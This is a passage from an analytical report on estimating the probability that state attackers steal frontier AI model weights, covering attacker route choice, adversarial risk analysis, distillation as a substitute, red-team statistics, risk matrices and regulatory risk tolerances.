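| Tries both routes, one after the other | 13.5% | 6.9% |

The last row assumes that the routes are independent and that a failed first try doesn't alert the developer. The improvement removes only a quarter of the risk when the attacker takes the better route, compared with half in a model where the attacker chooses a route at random.

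Using the wrong model of how attackers choose a route can also lead defenders to choose the wrong control. If the money spent on fixing the logins could instead have cut the chance of success on both routes to 5%, that option would look worse under a model in which attackers choose at random, at 5% against 3.5% for fixing the logins. But an attacker who takes the better route would succeed 5% of the time under that option, compared with 6% after the logins were fixed. Comparing two controls is usually easier than estimating the overall risk, but less so when the attacker changes route in response to the control.

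### The case against accident methods

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, the methods that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. Several of the methods used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure relied on the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. FAIR has the same structure, with threat event frequency in place of threat. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, criticised the formula, and Brown and Cox (2011) developed the criticism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

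1. Attackers gather information before deciding whether, where and when to attack.
2. The probability of each attack therefore depends on what the attacker knows.
3. The defender doesn't know everything the attacker knows.
4. The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's choices.
5. A defender who fills in the formula with honest, well-calibrated estimates can therefore still protect the wrong things.

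To show why it matters that attackers gather information, Brown and Cox invent two plans for a terrorist attack. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both.

If the attacker can learn nothing more, it will choose B, and protecting against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both plans. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it learns B would fail and switches to A. Protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting against B alone still saves 540,000. The attacker's ability to do research changes the best defence, even though the estimates of 30% and 60% were correct in both cases.

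If the attacker can research both plans, the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% if it can research neither. The other 28% of the time, it finds that neither plan would work and doesn't attack. Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case, but only the number of attacks is lowest. Similarly, an AI developer that sees few attempts may be facing a thief who has done more research.

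Past data can mislead a defender who knows less than the attacker. Brown and Cox give these invented records:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with B as with A, but a defender who sees only the bottom row would protect against A. If that protection pushes attackers from A to B, each group will succeed more often. A developer could make the same mistake if state services had mostly used stolen logins and criminals had mostly gone through suppliers. The developer can avoid this by making a separate estimate for each class of attacker, provided it can tell who made each attempt.

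The average success rate can also mislead when attackers choose their timing. Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time during the three months a year when a developer is moving servers and its defences are weak, and 4% of the time in the other nine months. The average is 8%, so two attempts a year at random times would give 0.16 expected thefts a year, but a service that made both attempts in the weak months would get 0.4. The formula misses this difference because it multiplies average threat by average vulnerability and leaves out the correlation between them, which is one of Cox's objections to it.

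An attacker who learns the defender's estimates can make them wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too hard. That leaves only the attack ranked third. Another attacker might use whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would have come true just as reliably. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping its estimates secret, but then outsiders can't check them.

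The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2008, when it reviewed the department's assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. Experts had directly supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions. The review committee said that for a problem this complex, such a probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the assessment until the department had corrected it. Its other reasons included mathematical mistakes and models more detailed than the data could support.

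### The defence

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, for terrorism as for natural disasters and engineered systems. They also argued that expected damage is a useful first indicator of risk. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show whether the critics' methods would work on problems of realistic size.

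Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They also pointed out that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can assign ordinary probabilities to an attacker's choices. A defender who knows that the attacker can research plan B can calculate a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, but they object to asking an expert for the final number without modelling the attacker's decision. For weight theft, their objection seems strongest when a developer is choosing between controls. Even a carefully considered prediction of two attempts a year doesn't by itself show how many to expect once the developer has improved its defences.

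Brown and Cox are less convincing when they cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert forecasts of political events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Superforecasters have done much better, at least on questions whose answers became public. Brown and Cox make a better point about an American project to predict international crises, in which simple models that mostly predicted that current conditions would continue came close to the project's accuracy targets but missed every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, anyone who has forecast "no confirmed theft of weights" for every frontier developer every year has been right so far but will miss the first theft.

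Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst plausible case. In the two-route example, this means cutting the risk from each route to 5%, because the worst case is then 5% instead of 6%. This could leave a higher risk than necessary. If the attacker would have kept trying the logins, fixing those alone would have left a risk of only 1%.

### Modelling the thief's decision

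Adversarial risk analysis is a way to estimate an attacker's choice without pretending to know the attacker's mind. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, describe the field as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) adapted it to computer security in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*. When the attacker can see the defences before acting, the method works like this:

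1. List the sets of controls the defender could adopt and the attacker's options, including doing nothing.
2. For one set of controls, write down how the attacker would value each option.
3. Give a range to everything the defender doesn't know about the attacker's aims and beliefs.
4. Draw a value from each range and find the attacker's best option. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Treat the share of draws in which an option comes out best as its probability.
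6. Repeat for the other sets of controls, and adopt the one with the best expected result for the defender.

For a state considering one operation to steal weights, an attempt is worthwhile if

believed chance of success × added value > cost of operation + expected cost of exposure.

The added value is how much more the state would gain from the weights than from its best alternative. The expected harm from exposure covers sanctions, expelled diplomats and lost access to other targets.

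Suppose the developer gives the added value a median of $1 billion and a 90% range of $100 million to $10 billion. It thinks the state would put its own chance of success at about 8% (2% to 32%) and its total cost at about $50 million ($12.5 million to $200 million). All the ranges are lognormal and independent, and all the figures are invented. An attempt then comes out as worthwhile in 60% of the draws. Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

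| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Actual success rate | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 8% | 4.8% |
| Better controls, and the state notices | 31% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Better controls, but the state doesn't notice | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| A substitute halves the added value | 45% | 8% | 3.6% |
| The state's total cost halves | 74% | 8% | 5.9% |
| The added value is five times as high | 87% | 8% | 7.0% |

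An analyst who assumed the chance of an attempt stayed at 60% would expect the better controls to cut the risk to a quarter of its previous level. If the state notices the controls, the risk falls to about an eighth, because an attempt is worth making less often. An analyst who ignores the attacker's choice can therefore understate a control's value as well as overstate it. However, controls deter the state only if it has no better route, and the two-route example shows what happens when it has one.

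Adversarial risk analysis has had little testing on opponents like these. Rios Insua and colleagues demonstrate it on a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff, whose competitor might try to knock its website offline. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies it to insiders, and lets the defender either model their decisions or estimate their behaviour directly. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) describes a designed experiment about routing a convoy through a city during an insurgency, in which the traveller gained an advantage from using the method. This result is encouraging, but the insurgents were invented, and a foreign intelligence service would be harder to model.

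*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that intruders in an unfamiliar network usually can't estimate how likely they are to succeed or get caught. An attacker who dislikes unknown odds may choose a familiar route over a better one, and a model in which attackers maximise expected value would then predict the wrong route.

### What game theory adds

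Game theorists solve the attacker's and defender's problems together. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In the two-route example, the developer may be able to cut the risk from either route to 1%, but not both. If the attacker can see which route has been fixed, the developer's best option is to fix the logins and accept a 6% risk. If the choice is secret, in equilibrium the developer chooses at random, fixing the logins with probability 7/12 and the supplier route with probability 5/12. The attacker takes the login route with probability 5/12, and the chance of theft is 3.9%. Secrecy lowers the risk by about two percentage points in this example.

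This calculation requires both sides to know all the success rates, and each to know that the other knows them. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call such assumptions unrealistic. Games that allow private information still usually assume that both sides start from the same probabilities about it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that a game may have several equilibria, with no way to tell which one an opponent will follow.

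Shared knowledge would also have made the earlier simulation's estimates far too confident. If the developer knew that the state's figures were exactly the medians, the expected gain would be $80 million against a cost of $50 million, and an attempt would be certain. A substitute that halved the added value would reduce the expected gain to $40 million, and the state would make no attempt. The probability of an attempt would therefore fall from 100% to 0%, whereas in the simulation, which used ranges, it fell from 60% to 45%.

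Adversarial risk analysis uses only the defender's beliefs. A developer that is 80% sure the attacker will try the logins should fix them, for an expected risk of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If the attacker uses the supplier instead, the risk is 6%. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent's probable action is the hardest input to obtain. The developer may not even know whether the attacker looks for an equilibrium, follows habit or tries to guess what the developer expects. When the developer has no good evidence on these points, the equilibrium is at least a useful check.

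### Would a state still want the weights?

A state that doesn't steal a model can train its own, hire people who know how a rival builds models, or download an open one. Its companies can also copy a closed model's behaviour by querying it in bulk, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI attributed industrial-scale distillation to six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the firms had drawn on variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The agencies called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

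Distillation has an advantage over theft for a country short of chips. CNAS points out that the model being copied runs on American infrastructure, which leaves Chinese developers' own computing power free for other uses. A thief has to run stolen weights on its own chips. Distillation also requires no access to the weights, so it bypasses the defences around them.

All this should make theft less attractive, but perhaps not by much. In the simulation, a substitute that halved the added value of the weights lowered the chance of an attempt only from 60% to 45%. The companies that distil models are separate from the services that run espionage operations, and the agencies describe the Chinese government as aware of the distillation, not as directing it. An intelligence service may want a model for its own purposes, whatever the companies already have. A state can also do both, and CNAS lists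 industrial espionage alongside distillation as ways for China to overcome its shortage of computing power.

Theft and distillation may even complement each other. A thief with the weights could query the stolen model without limits or account bans, and could read the step-by-step reasoning that many American developers hide. It could then train its own models on the output. Theft would also give it unreleased models, which outsiders can't query.

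A model's answers reveal much less about how the developer trained it than about what it can do, so attackers who can distill a model still have much of their reason to steal its training methods. Hiring a rival's researchers is a closer substitute for stealing those methods, though it becomes theft if they bring confidential files with them. Easy substitutes probably reduce attempts to steal released models somewhat, and do little to reduce attempts to steal unreleased models or algorithmic secrets.

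Blocking distillation could therefore increase attempts to steal weights, just as fixing the logins sent the attacker to the supplier. The three agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another. In the simulation, if these measures restored the full added value of the weights, the chance of an attempt would rise from 45% back to 60%. Developers still have good reasons to block distillation, but they should expect to need stronger protection for their weights when they do.

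Firms that distil models have adapted quickly. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In another case, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in parallel. Redirecting queries is far easier than redirecting an espionage operation, so this is only weak evidence about how fast a state would turn to theft.

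Other changes could raise the number of attempts. A wider gap between closed and open models, or a belief that the leading model could speed up AI research, would make the weights more valuable. AI hacking tools could make operations cheaper. In a military crisis, a government might stop worrying about exposure. A worse chip shortage could either raise or lower the number of attempts, since it makes an already trained model more valuable but leaves the thief less able to run it.

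### Probabilities that assume an attempt

A developer can test its own defences but not a state's intentions, so an estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds is easier to justify than an estimate of the chance that one happens. Similarly, the National Research Council's committee called the first stage of the department's bioterrorism model "a distracting embellishment" and advised removing it. That stage estimated how often terrorist groups would start attacks.

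Even when an estimate assumes that an attempt occurs, the attacker can still choose the route and the timing. In the two-route example, the developer should therefore report the 6% success rate of an attacker who takes the better route, not the 3.5% average. In the example of the server move, it should report 20%, not 8%. A red team can come closer to these conditions if the developer tells it about the controls and lets it choose its own route and date. The result is the probability that an operation of a given class succeeds when the attackers know the defences and choose when to act. Requirements stated against a class of attacker need this kind of probability.

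The number of attempts can then be an explicit assumption, which readers can replace with their own estimate. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, the annual probability of theft is 0.6% at one attempt every ten years, 6% at one a year and 26% at five a year.

Some researchers would replace the probability of an attack with a different measure. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) proposes rating how possible each outcome is on a scale where the most likely outcome scores 1 and the scores needn't add up to 1. An attack and no attack could then both score 1. This avoids falsely claiming to know what a state will do, but nobody can multiply such a score by a success rate to get an expected number of thefts. The National Research Council's committee considered other ways to handle uncertainty and concluded that probability theory was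 adequate, though it criticized where the department had got its probabilities.

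## Testing an estimate of an event not yet observed

Waiting to see whether a theft occurs is a slow way to test an estimate of weight theft. A developer with a true annual risk of 2% has an 82% chance of going ten years without a theft, and one with a risk of 5% still has a 60% chance. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, describe the same difficulty in safety engineering. If analysts predict one accident in a million years, a plant lifetime of 40 years without an accident is almost no evidence that they were right, because that record would also be 96% likely if the true rate were one accident in a thousand years.

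How accurate an estimate has to be depends on its use. Suppose regulators allow an aircraft system ten dangerous faults per 10 million flight hours, and engineers estimate eight. The system meets the limit only if the estimate is no more than two faults too low. Engineers who only want to find weak points in a design can tolerate much larger errors. Rae and colleagues looked for research on whether quantified risk assessment works for either purpose and found very little. They believe it probably helps people design safer systems when done well, but they reject the claim that its totals are accurate enough to compare with a limit.

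### Five partial tests

Analysts can still test an estimate of weight theft indirectly.

| Test | Example for weight theft | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | A steady 10% annual risk implies 41% over five years, so an analyst who gives 20% has made a mistake | Consistent figures that are all wrong |
| Agreement between independent teams | Two teams assess the same developer without seeing each other's work | A mistake that both teams make |
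| Sensitivity to inputs | The analyst varies each input across its plausible range | A cause that the model leaves out |
| Accuracy on parts that people can observe | The model predicts how often a red team will get past each control | Parts nobody can observe, such as a state's intentions |
| Accuracy on similar events | The same method predicts ordinary breaches or insurance claims | Differences between criminals and states |

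Disagreement between teams is more informative than agreement. If one team estimates a 0.5% annual risk and another estimates 20%, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of six or more. If both estimate 5%, they may agree only because they relied on the same RAND report. In safety engineering, independent analysts' results for the same installation can differ by orders of magnitude.

An estimate becomes more defensible each time it passes a test it could have failed. Nobody has published an estimate of weight theft that has passed all five tests.

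### How security models have performed

Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed attempts from 1981 to 2008 to measure security, and classified them partly by how they were validated. Researchers had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability engineering, but Verendel found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear".

Even plentiful data on real incidents can mislead. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK* (2021), show that simple comparisons can make security spending and software updates look harmful, because companies that spend and update more suffer more compromises. One reason, according to Gandal, Moore and colleagues in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, is that many firms invest only after an incident. Valuable targets also tend to spend more and attract more attackers. Suppose strong controls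 halve the success rate of an attack from 8% to 4%, but developers with those controls face five attempts a year while others face one. The developers with strong controls would average 0.2 thefts a year, compared with 0.08 for the others.

Woods and Böhme report that, once researchers allow for these differences, measures of security help explain which organisations suffer compromises, especially when a study uses several measures at once. They still conclude that the evidence cannot show which controls reduce harm.

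Three years later, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reached more optimistic conclusions, partly because it included industry studies that drew on insurance claims. It reviewed 18 studies of real organisations. Reducing the number of ways into a network and installing security updates quickly were consistently the most effective measures. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that had hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

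The review also shows that a control's success rate can differ greatly between settings. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of account compromise by 99%. In Marsh's study of whole organisations, it was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the 11 controls. The difference might arise because companies use it patchily or because Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. A study of Google accounts supports the second explanation. Authentication through a device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks got through four times as often. State attackers would presumably succeed more often still, so an analyst who used the 99% figure in a model of weight theft could greatly overstate the protection.

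Insurers' models of cyber catastrophes are perhaps the closest commercial equivalent to a model of weight theft, because they also estimate rare and very large losses. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, found no credible scholarly test of whether these models work. Singh (2024), in *Cyber models view of risk not necessarily converging*, reports that three leading models' estimates of the loss from a 1-in-200-year event ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 or more.

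According to Carrier Management (2023), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter believed that such models were gradually converging as more data became available. However, Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the lens* (2024) warned that some of the differences could fluctuate as vendors reacted to recent events. If the models converge because their makers use the same few incidents, their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

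The loss record is too short to show whether an estimate for a rare event is right. Johansmeyer cites a count of 16 cyber events since 1999 that caused losses across many organisations, with a combined cost of about $260 billion. In a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, an attack on financial services costs $3.5 trillion, more than 13 times that total. The gap doesn't refute the scenario, because nobody expected such an attack every few decades. Even for a loss estimated to occur once in 200 years, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be 88% if the estimate were right and 61% if the true frequency were once in 50 years.

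### Claims that no evidence could refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no test can refute some claims about security. Someone who calls a system insecure without giving a deadline can say after every year without a breach that it just hasn't happened yet. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

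The same applies to the claim that a control is necessary. To refute it, someone would have to show that a system without the control will never be breached, which no one can observe. A claim that a set of controls is sufficient is easier to test, because one successful attack refutes it. Herley concludes that security advice tends to accumulate, because new attacks justify adding controls but no observation can justify removing one. Taken literally, the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts requires people to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

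RAND's benchmark for SL5 is eight independent layers. A year without a known theft could not refute the claim that a developer needs all eight, but one theft by an OC5 attacker from a developer with all eight would count against the claim that they are enough. Herley assumes, however, that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. If a state copies the weights and nobody notices, the claim that eight layers are enough may still seem to hold.

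Expressing an estimate as a number helps somewhat because the analyst has to be specific. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a predicted tenfold increase in damage is much easier to check than a "significant" one. An estimated 10% chance of theft within five years has a deadline, although one developer's experience can hardly refute it. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a control should make an observable difference. For example, a developer can test this year whether a barrier stops 95% of intruders who already have an employee's login.

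*Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. For weight theft, most of those counterexamples will have to come from red teams and near misses.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of a meltdown before they had seen one in a large commercial reactor. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) put it at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of roughly 1 in 3,000.

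Fuel then melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied 0.7 meltdowns. There were three accidents, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately, so the observed rate was four to seven times the central estimate and close to the upper bound.

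This comparison is harsh because the analysts had studied two American plants, and Chernobyl's reactor was a very different Soviet design. American commercial reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%, so a single accident is weak evidence against the estimate. Whether the study's total looks wrong depends on which reactors are included, just as the base rate of intrusion depends on which companies are included.

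The total was also the least useful part of the work. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as larger contributors to risk than the huge pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on.

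Later analyses drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power at a nuclear plant, and American regulators adopted a rule on it in 1988. At Fukushima, a tsunami caused such a loss by flooding the backup generators, which was a common-cause failure.

Rae and colleagues recommend using risk assessment to find and reduce risks without relying heavily on the accuracy of the totals. For an AI developer, discovering that three controls depend on one login service may be more useful than the resulting probability of theft. The developer's totals will probably be less reliable than the nuclear ones, because reactor analysts had failure records for pumps and valves and did not have to predict an opponent's actions.

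### When the model itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

P(theft) = P(theft if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(theft if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a risk model gives a 0.1% annual chance of theft. The analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk model is badly flawed, and that the annual chance of theft would then be 10%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%, about 11 times the risk model's result.

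| Model's annual probability | Overall annual probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 0% | 1.0% |

When the model's result is below about 0.1%, its exact value hardly affects the overall estimate. More than nine-tenths of the 1.09% comes from the possibility that the model is flawed, so a very low figure mostly reflects the analyst's confidence in the model. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who, discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in almost any argument.

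A 10% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. If an analyst is 97% sure of the theory, 95% sure that the model applies it adequately and 98% sure of the arithmetic, the chance that all three are sound is about 90%. For weight theft, the theory might wrongly treat attempts as random, the model might omit the login service, and someone might misplace a decimal point. About 11% of statistical results contained errors in a sample of *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers that Ord and colleagues cite. The FAIR Institute's lost-laptop example shows that risk analysts make such mistakes too.

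When a model gives a probability of 0.1%, almost any alternative is higher, so a flaw in the model is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high. For moderate figures, a flaw could just as easily make the estimate too high. If the model gave 30% and the other assumptions stayed the same, the overall probability would fall to 28%.

The objection that both 10% figures are guesses is harder to answer. If each could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.14% to 4.1%. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available and argue that crude ones are enough to change how people see a very low estimate. They are right, but the correction supports doubting the 0.1% estimate more strongly than it supports accepting 1.09% in its place.

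If a second, independent model also gives 0.1% and has its own 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%, and the overall probability falls to about 0.2%. Two models that rely on the same experts or the same network diagram would lower it much less.

### What red teams can show

Red-team exercises provide some of the best direct evidence about a developer's defences. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate:

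p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A developer would have to defeat 59 attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets Dean's standard of a 95% chance of defeating an attempt. If each attempt took two months and they ran one after another, they would take nearly ten years. If each had the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, they would cost $590 million.

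Even 59 failed attempts would be weaker evidence than they appear, because attempts by one team using the same tools against the same network are not independent. If the team doesn't know about a flaw during one attempt, it probably won't know about it during the next. Hiring several teams with different backgrounds would help, though the developer would be changing its systems in the meantime.

A hired red team also can't legally use some of a state's methods, such as blackmail or tampering with hardware. Suppose a state operation has a 5% chance of success through methods the red team can use, and a separate 10% chance through methods it can't. Even if the red team failed a thousand times, the state would still have at least a 10% chance of success.

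A successful break-in shows that the controls were insufficient against the team that carried it out, but it doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed. One success in one attempt is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Once the developer fixes the flaw, the result no longer describes the current system.

Red teams are most useful for testing individual parts of an estimate. Suppose an analyst has assumed that an access check fails 10% of the time, and a red team gets past it in six of 20 independent trials. The assumption is probably wrong, because a check with a 10% failure rate would fail six or more times in only about 1% of such tests. The developer can also give the team a working employee account to start from. This skips blackmailing an employee, which the team can't legally do, and tests what a state could do next, although a state may have better tools.

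### Colour ratings and risk matrices

Organisations that distrust such numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a colour to each pair of likelihood and impact bands. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "medium" likelihood starts at 10% a year and "medium" impact runs from $100 million to $1 billion. A theft scenario with a probability of 11% a year and a $110 million loss is medium on both scales and is rated yellow. Another with a probability of 9% a year and a $900 million loss has low likelihood and medium impact, and is rated green. The expected loss is about $12 million a year for the yellow scenario and $81 million for the green one.

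Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent losses tend to be small and rare ones large. They can then be "worse than useless", ranking risks less accurately than a random ordering would. Theft from AI developers probably fits this pattern, because careless leaks of minor secrets are common and state thefts of frontier weights, if they happen at all, are rare and serious.

Wide bands also hide important differences. RAND's lowest feasibility score, for example, covers both a 0.1% and a 15% chance of success. Narrower bands at the low end reduce this problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposed ten-level matrix for AI risks, with defined odds for each likelihood band and bands that span orders of magnitude.

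Matrices are quick to fill in, most managers can read them, and readers are unlikely to mistake "yellow" for a measurement. Rae and colleagues warn that many flaws in quantified assessments are also likely to be common in qualitative ones, and they found no good evidence that either approach leads to safer systems. A numerical range such as 1% to 10% a year can be as cautious as a colour and is easier to check. But someone who doesn't know whether a state will attempt a theft once a year or once in 20 years has no better basis for choosing a range than for choosing a colour.

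## From a modelled probability to a security requirement

A developer that estimates its annual risk of weight theft at 1% to 10% still has to decide whether that is too high. That depends on its risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given loss over a given period that it will accept. A risk model can't determine this tolerance, because it depends on what people gain by taking the risk and who would suffer the loss. Other dangerous industries have used risk tolerances for decades, and their regulators have had to explain how they chose them.

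### How other fields choose a tolerance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals held that living near a reactor should not add significantly to the risks people already face. The chance that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby should therefore be at most 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents combined. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal allowed a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. Because that figure is hard to apply to engineering decisions, such as which pump to use, the commission also adopted a more practical target of at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

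A limit on each person's risk treats 100 accidents that kill one person each the same as one accident that kills 100. Regulators who want to distinguish them use an F–N curve, a loss exceedance curve that shows how often accidents kill N or more people instead of how often losses exceed a sum of money. The regulators draw a limit on the same graph, and a plant's curve has to stay below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The HSE based this limit partly on its study of the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, near London. Analysts usually extend the British limit so that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, while Dutch guidelines require them to be 100 times as rare.

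The slope of the limit would also matter for weight theft. Suppose a board accepts a 5% annual chance of a theft that costs it more than $1 billion. The limits below extend that invented figure in both ways and compare it with the earlier simulation of ordinary state operations.

| Cost to the developer | Simulated annual chance of a theft costing more | British-style limit | Dutch-style limit |
|---|---|---|---|
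| $1 billion | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

The developer meets only one of these limits, the British-style one for losses above $100 billion, because the simulation used a lognormal distribution. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the developer could easily exceed that limit too.

British law also requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same test as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner's death, in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards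 a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must keep looking for precautions worth taking.

Suppose a control would cost a developer $25 million a year and cut the annual probability of a $1 billion theft from 5% to 4%. It would save $10 million a year on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the developer could refuse the control only by showing that $25 million is grossly disproportionate to $10 million. The courts have never fixed a ratio, but British safety regulators have used multiples of up to about ten, so this developer would probably have to buy the control.

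The reasons behind these tolerances do not fully apply to AI. Weight theft has no everyday rate to use as a comparison, as fatal accidents do. A government could perhaps require that theft add only a small fraction to the harm people already do with models that anyone can download, but it would then have to estimate both the added harm and the existing harm.

### From a tolerance to a success rate

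Once someone has chosen a tolerance, the arithmetic is easy. If P is the highest acceptable probability of at least one theft in T years, the highest acceptable rate is

rate = −ln(1 − P) / T.

If the developer tolerates a 5% chance of theft over five years, the expected rate can be at most 0.0513 / 5 = 0.0103, or about 0.01 thefts a year. If ordinary state operations make two attempts a year, each attempt can have at most about a 0.5% chance of success. In the running example each has an 8% chance, so the developer would have to make success about 16 times less likely.

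The calculation also works in reverse, from a security standard to a probability of theft. The AI 2027 standard is a 95% chance of defeating an attempt. A developer that meets this standard and faces two attempts a year, or ten over five years, has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one theft in that time, which is eight times the tolerance.

| Attempts per year | Allowed success rate for a 1% risk over five years | For a 5% risk | For a 20% risk |
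|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.51% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.22% |

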